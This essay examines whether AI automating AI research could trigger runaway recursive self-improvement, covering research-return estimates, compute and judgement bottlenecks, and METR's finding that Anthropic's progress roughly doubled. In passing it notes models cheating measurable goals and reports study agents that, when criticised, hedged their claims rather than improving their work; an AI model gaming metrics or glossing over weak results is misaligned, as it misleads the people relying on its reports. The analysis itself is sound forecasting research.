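| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming software | 1.1 | | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Image recognition, from papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
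| Image recognition, from researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Software for logic puzzles | 3.5 | | Epoch AI, in Forethought |

Most central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies wholly above it.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. Tadepalli estimated this growth by combining METR's time horizon with data on how long skilled people need for each task in METR's test set. If research work is spread over long and short tasks in the same way as the test set, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The r for capability is then 3.45, far above the r of 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli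 drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and 49 per cent led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a sturdier result.

### Why the estimates are weak

Efficiency is hard to measure. Chess engines have ratings going back many years, but for the other fields Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate and had to assume that the rate of progress was constant. Chess, which has the best data, also has the lowest central estimate in the table.

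Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all the methods behind a modern system. If research effort triples every year, r could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

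Research effort is no easier to count, because ideas cross from one field to another. Language models depend on residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, which came from research on image recognition. Counting only papers about language leaves out that work, and counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out the university research the company learned from. These omissions probably make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill think universities' research staff and computing power grew more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

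A more serious problem is that the estimates could be too high. Researchers and compute grew together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the progress. If efficiency rose largely because researchers could run more experiments, adding millions of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips wouldn't repeat the gains. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case where extra labour always helps but compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Only the remaining third then grows with the AI workforce, so every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The value for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63 and the one for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42, and none of their estimates stays above 1.

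Speed is also hard to estimate from the data, because it depends on the gap between λ and β rather than on their ratio, r. Ho and Whitfill think the data are too thin to estimate each exponent separately. Earlier estimates of λ were above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the estimate of r is more reliable than the separate estimates of λ and β.

Even a perfect estimate would come from conditions unlike those under full automation. In the economies that Jones had in mind, the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it would allow any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The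 economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that includes a limit on simultaneous work, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to fit to data.

They conclude that more statistical analysis of old data won't settle much. They would rather see experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and comparing how many improvements each team finds.

### The strength of the loop today

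Everything so far concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make progress 0.6 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.6. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because a gain must pass through every link before it returns to where it started.

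Their loop has three links:

- More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. This link is r again, with effort counted as people and compute together. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- Higher efficiency makes models more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Going by how scores have risen with training compute, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
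- More capable models add research effort. They found almost no direct evidence on this link, so they worked out how strong it would have to be.

If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself when each 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to at least 1 per cent more research effort. A 1 per cent gain adds only 0.065 points to the index, so each one-point rise has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

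One estimate of the real figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent.

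The 9 per cent figure is rough, and most of its problems probably make it too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also describes engineers' work, and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour made up a third of that effort, the same gain would be worth about 3 per cent a point. The staff who reported the gain were also answering a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

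On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Suppose that the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last eight raised this to four times. Each early point then raised productivity by about 5 per cent, and each later one by about 13 per cent, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising. The calculation also leaves out a second, slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. This adds to the strength of the loop inside the laboratory.

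This is all consistent with an r above 1. At 9 per cent a point, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency produces about 0.6 per cent more research effort. After full automation, in the simple model with no shortage of compute, it produces 1 per cent more, because the company can run 1 per cent more AI researchers. If r is 1.2, the strength of the whole loop is about 0.7 today and 1.2 after full automation. The loop would therefore fade today but accelerate after full automation, even though new ideas are equally hard to find in both cases.

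However, the threshold falls as r rises. If r is 0.83, the value for chess, each point would have to be worth about 19 per cent. If r is 1.89, the highest estimate for language models, 8 per cent would be enough, and the generous figure of 9 per cent would exceed the threshold. So the finding that today's loop is too weak depends partly on setting r at 1.

### Naam's case that returns are too low

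In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the shortfall is much larger. Using the model by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. With a threshold of 15 per cent, that estimate implies that each point on the index is worth only 1.5 to 3 per cent. This is plausible for today's loop, since counting labour as a third of research effort already lowers the figure to 3 per cent.

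Naam argues more broadly that every stage of AI development has diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

The best argument against judging the loop's strength after automation by its present strength is that people still do part of the work, which limits how much a better model can add. This limit loosens as AI takes over more tasks and disappears if AI takes over all of them. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. The growing resources needed for research do not by themselves show that the loop is weak, because r already includes them. Hardware research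 also needed ever more resources, yet its r was five or more.

In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) argues that diminishing returns remain even if AI does all the research and coding. Running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but on harder problems the benefit of each extra agent shrinks very quickly and may disappear. In Jones's equation, this would mean a lower λ for AI than for people. With β at 0.5, a λ of 0.6 gives an r of 1.2. If copies of one model think so alike that λ is only 0.4, r falls to 0.8 and the loop fades even after full automation.

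This objection is stronger than the one about today's loop, because the historical estimates of r come from human researchers, who differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. But Naam's evidence concerns today's models, and Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would like. Later models may be better researchers as well as more numerous, and a test of many identical agents can't measure the effect of better researchers.

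### How far an explosion could go

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because there must be some limit to what software can get out of a given set of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation of how much progress would happen before software reaches that limit. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. It assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check whether the new systems are safe.

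One of the three inputs that matter most is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. This is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. They gave higher answers when asked about each source of the speed-up separately.

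Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates further after the initial jump. It adjusted the historical estimates down because compute is fixed, and up because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous.

The last input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. About four of these would make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest would come from better data and learning methods than people have, and their number is largely guesswork.

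In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and efficiency can grow ten-billion-fold before reaching the limit, which is about 33 doublings. Then r drops below 1 after six doublings, when efficiency has grown 64-fold. In this middle case, most of the improvement would therefore happen while progress was slowing, but the slowdown would begin from a speed several times today's.

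Over many runs with different inputs, the results were as follows.

| Total AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first ChatGPT. A "year" of progress here means a year at the past pace, which came from extra compute as well as better software. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to each, so for software alone to deliver three years of overall progress in one year, it would have to make six years of its usual progress. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either efficiency to increase tenfold 30 times over or an entirely new kind of AI.

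Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. The most uncertain input is the distance to the limits. The simulation also assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it would miss a breakthrough that changed how AI works or a dead end soon after full automation. Holding compute fixed makes the forecast more cautious, since companies would probably keep buying chips.

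The value of r, the returns to extra research labour when compute is fixed, is also disputed. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, while Ho and Whitfill's estimates, after they divide by three, run from about 0.3 to 0.6. Much of the difference comes from how much each side thinks smarter researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

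## What could hold the loop back

### Compute for experiments

AI developers use most of their research computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. If AI took over the research, millions of AI researchers would have to share this computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

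How much the shortage matters depends on whether labour can substitute for compute. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. A bakery with one oven won't bake much more bread by hiring more bakers, unless they find ways to fit more loaves into the oven. In research, careful thought can replace some experiments, because good researchers pick better ideas and test them on smaller models, but large experiments are still eventually necessary.

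Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. If labour L and research compute K have equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1)/s

When s is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows by what factor research effort grows if AI multiplies the labour while compute stays the same.

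| Labour grows | s = 0.5 (complements) | s = 1 | s = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never more than double, however many researchers AI supplies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this kind of formula into Jones's equation to work out when progress would accelerate. If the elasticity, s, is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, as before. If s is 1, only labour's share of λ counts, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of r by three. If s is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

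Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from what companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

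Their second estimate supports the opposite conclusion. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger, so useful experiments may have to grow along with companies' main training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Each calculation had become cheaper, but each near-frontier experiment had become more expensive because it needed so many more calculations. With this measure, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

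Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, though it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to separate. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also far from the Epoch AI figure, which implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

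The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for training, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. That is true if the experiments use a model of fixed capability. The savings don't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful, and the experiments fall just as far behind it as before.

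Researchers could get more out of the same chips by extrapolating better from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, those chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research might improve the methods. Whitfill and Wu's model holds skill at extrapolation constant. If AI systems doing research were better at it than people, the effect would be like adding chips.

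Even good extrapolation might not be enough if some improvements only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that methods for the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company that stopped buying chips might run out of new methods that suit its current scale and stall. But companies have been scaling up for years, which gave them reason to look for methods that suit bigger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

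Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, staff and compute are complements.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work in a research project 100 times faster than people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of AI work, so it goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would only make it ten times faster, because the 10 days of human work would remain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

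| Share of the work AI does | Gain if AI is 100 times faster | Gain if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |

The tasks left to people put a ceiling on overall speed, so once AI is fast, automating more tasks helps far more than making the AI faster. The ceiling therefore matters less if automation keeps spreading. If people's share of the tasks starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the ceiling rises from 10 times the old speed to 20, 40 and then 80 times.

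In Tadepalli's model the loop raises its own ceiling, and each halving raises it by more than this, because plenty of one kind of research work can partly make up for a shortage of another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), using a model of the wider economy in which hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

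These results assume that the human share of the work keeps shrinking, which it may not. The last few per cent may consist of tasks that nobody knows how to describe, let alone test, and Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks are likely to remain or how much they would matter. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so it favours an explosion more than a full model would. But even if people always had to do 10 per cent of the work, research could still go nine times as fast as it used to, provided nothing else slowed it down.

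### Training time

Faster thinking doesn't shorten a three-month training run. With four runs a year, each run would need to bring a 1.8-fold improvement to match recent progress of about tenfold a year, and a 5.6-fold improvement to reach a thousandfold. Long runs therefore limit the pace only if the gain from each run is also limited.

Companies can also improve a finished model between main training runs by training it further on particular skills, giving it tools, or changing how it works through a problem. Forethought cites an analysis of these post-training methods which found that a single innovation often improved performance in a particular field as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. An AI workforce could test many of these methods during the next main run.

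Better algorithms can also shorten the main training run. If efficiency rises fourfold between two runs, a company can train the next model with twice as much effective compute in half the time. Repeating this would cut a three-month run to six weeks, then three weeks, but each generation would improve less than it could have with a full-length run.

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and they don't know how much these workarounds can help. Post-training gains in one field may not carry over to others, and a company that relied on them for long might still need a new base model. But training time alone seems unlikely to make the loop fade.

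### Data and feedback

Until recently, models learned mainly from internet text and expert-written examples. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Experts may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that surpass them.

Progress in mathematics and coding has depended on practice problems with answers that a program can check. Each check takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts. In biology, somebody may have to run a laboratory experiment to learn whether an idea works. Faster thinking by AI doesn't make cells grow faster, so the experiment can still take weeks, and its result may be ambiguous.

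AI research is closer to coding than to biology, because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure the result. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies on this in his case for superintelligence by 2030, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a metric is the easy part, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a program can measure without the model finding a way to cheat.

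Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that good measures of AI progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel adds that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can measure progress in AI, but it is less convincing about skills that none of these tests covers, such as managing a team or knowing what a client really wants.

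Patel also paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, of how much progress in the main training run came from better data. Han compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and both require expertise only in machine learning. AI that could do machine-learning research could presumably do this work too, so the need for better data may not hold the loop back.

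The study covers only public data for the main training run, so it leaves out the expert-written examples and practice tasks that companies use afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering brings a one-time gain, while AI could help produce practice tasks for much longer. If so, data is more likely to determine which abilities the loop improves than to stop it.

### Narrow gains and broad ones

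The loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the narrow abilities that feed back into research can therefore accelerate while the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes half as long as the one before, but improves AI's ability to run a hospital by only half as much. Progress in AI research would explode, but AI's hospital skills would improve at a constant pace. This could happen if research skills grow with every gain in efficiency, while hospital skills also require experience that AI can't get in a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the narrow acceleration to extend to other subjects where answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and software.

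Patel thinks progress in narrow areas will spread to others. Patel considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard math problems, but can't do a video editor's job. Yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated those two models, and expects broadly capable systems to follow.

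That comparison is evidence that general improvements carry over to many tasks. But between GPT-3 and GPT-6, companies also added enormous amounts of compute, paid experts for examples and learned from hundreds of millions of users. A year of research inside a data centre would include much less of this. Patel's prediction therefore depends on AI researchers finding a way for models to learn new jobs from little experience, as people do. Cunningham and colleagues likewise mention that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a method that lets models keep learning while they work. Such a discovery would quickly extend a narrow acceleration to many more tasks.

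### Organisation and judgement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI will become central to AI development but doesn't expect runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement requires models to improve themselves, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions. As a company adds agents and compute, more of the work is repeated or lost, so progress will look in retrospect closer to linear than exponential.

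Lambert's most specific argument is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that improves one often damages another. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together, a skill that existing benchmarks hardly test.

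Lambert also appeals to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that further progress in understanding intelligence gets harder as knowledge grows. Lambert quotes a passage that uses a peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900 as evidence. This argument adds little, since estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The point about combining many ideas is stronger, because those estimates are based on the work of human researchers, who could combine them.

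The most direct evidence on whether AI can do such work comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study of agents and unpublished NeurIPS papers that Salvaggio described. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each paper's research question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model and separate credits for experiments.

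The original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors', but dropped its most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent even half of the money for running the model. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their work wasn't good enough, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better approach.

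The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical problem, a bug in the software running the agents. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures of judgement.

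The study was small, with two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Newer models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, as Anthropic argues, companies could automate a great deal of development without automating open-ended research.

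The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts found, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, companies could use those judgements to train AI to do better research, much as they train it in mathematics with programs that check answers. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

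Poor judgement also makes a shortage of compute worse. An AI researcher that picks weak ideas needs more experiments for each discovery, so a million such researchers would use up the available compute without achieving much.

### Slower loops through chips and money

So far we have assumed that the stock of chips is fixed, but AI could help increase it. AI could design better chips, AI and robots could build more of them, and AI companies could use their growing revenue to buy more.

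Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each technological loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The slower loops have better odds because progress in hardware has responded more strongly to research effort than progress in software, and a second factory can copy the first without new ideas. But a loop that depends on building new factories can take decades to have much effect, even if it is almost certain to accelerate.

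The money loop is already running inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that these companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still pay for most of their spending. In the wider economy the loop looks weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition can also slow data-centre construction, and at least 20 American projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

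Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain growth alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes further software progress, measured as the absolute amount gained each year, 0.7 per cent faster. Steady percentage growth requires 1 per cent, so software has a shortfall of 0.3 and its growth rate would fall if it relied on this loop alone. Suppose the figure for hardware is 0.6, a shortfall of 0.4. If a 1 per cent improvement in either one also makes progress in the other 0.4 per cent faster, the pair accelerates when the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. The cross-effects give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so growth accelerates. With cross-effects of 0.3, the first product would be only 0.09, and both growth rates would fall.

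Davidson and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of research sectors, and include the loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating software research fully and research in other sectors by only 5 per cent leads to a singularity within six years.

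The simulation's literal infinity is no more believable than the one in Jones's equation. The more important result is that the simulation needs so little automation outside software to get there. This suggests that anyone who expects a compute shortage to stop the loop should also explain why AI won't help relieve it.

Even without that help, the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the need to run experiments limited progress, its pace would depend on how fast companies could add chips. That would rule out fitting years of progress into a few months, but AI would still advance quickly by the standards of any other industry.

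### Which bottlenecks have the best support

From the best supported to the least, the bottlenecks rank as follows.

1. Compute for experiments. This would still apply to AI that matched the best human researchers, and it is the only bottleneck whose strength anyone has tried to estimate from the companies' own spending. The answer could still go either way, because the two estimates contradict each other.
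2. Judgement, and the tasks it leaves to people. Kirgis and colleagues observed the failures directly, in two different models. That is good evidence about the loop in mid-2026 and much weaker evidence about later models, particularly if companies can train judgement as they have trained mathematical skill.
3. Data and slow feedback. Rapid progress in subjects with checkable answers is a good reason to expect uneven gains. There is less reason to expect AI research itself to stall, since so much of it is measurable.
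4. Training time. Nobody disputes that the runs are long, but companies have several ways to improve models faster than they complete main runs.
5. Friction in large organisations. Lambert's case draws on experience of how developers build models, and it may well be right about how much effort they will waste. But nobody has measured whether the losses grow faster than the AI workforce does, as they would have to for progress to become linear.

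## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI could make each researcher far more productive without making models improve any faster, if shortages of compute or judgement hold research back as much as sceptics expect. Several groups tried to check this in 2026 by measuring both researchers' productivity and the pace of model improvement. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has kept much of it secret.

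### From lines of code to research progress

By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, but this share is a poor measure of progress. An engineer can have Claude write 80 per cent of a program without getting more done than they would have by hand. The share also can't go above 100 per cent, even if research keeps getting faster.

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

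Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code might raise research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their research output rises about 2.8-fold (the square root of eight) in the simplest economic model.

This result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers have moved time to other tasks and now spend 17 per cent of it coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, AI must have made coding about 23 times faster, and research output rises 2.75-fold. If code substitutes well, researchers spend 83 per cent of their time coding, AI has made coding about five times faster, and research output rises 2.9-fold.

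The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early-2025 trial, software developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up high-stakes code less than routine code, which reduces the gain in research output to about twofold. Staff may also write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as METR's example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa's central estimate, after these doubts, is about 2.5-fold.

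A 2.8-fold gain in labour would make AI progress less than 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research effort and compute 0.45. With compute unchanged, the labour gain makes research about 1.8 times as fast, so writing eight times as much code may not even double the rate of progress.

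Some of Anthropic's other figures are closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But agents are already best at tasks like this, with one number to improve. By August, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the work the company measured, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026).

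### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

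The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
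| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. News summaries tended to omit that METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and that METR is unsure how closely these track broader ability in the real world. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

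Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models don't fit the account that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see the data that way.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when AI was less capable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

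METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life", Bot Mutiny reports. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That second finding is relevant to the dispute over compute and judgement, but outsiders can't examine METR's reasons for it.

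Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

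Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80 per cent figure and on the lack of bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most for recursive self-improvement. They can still see the index estimate, its interval and how the estimate changes with the method.

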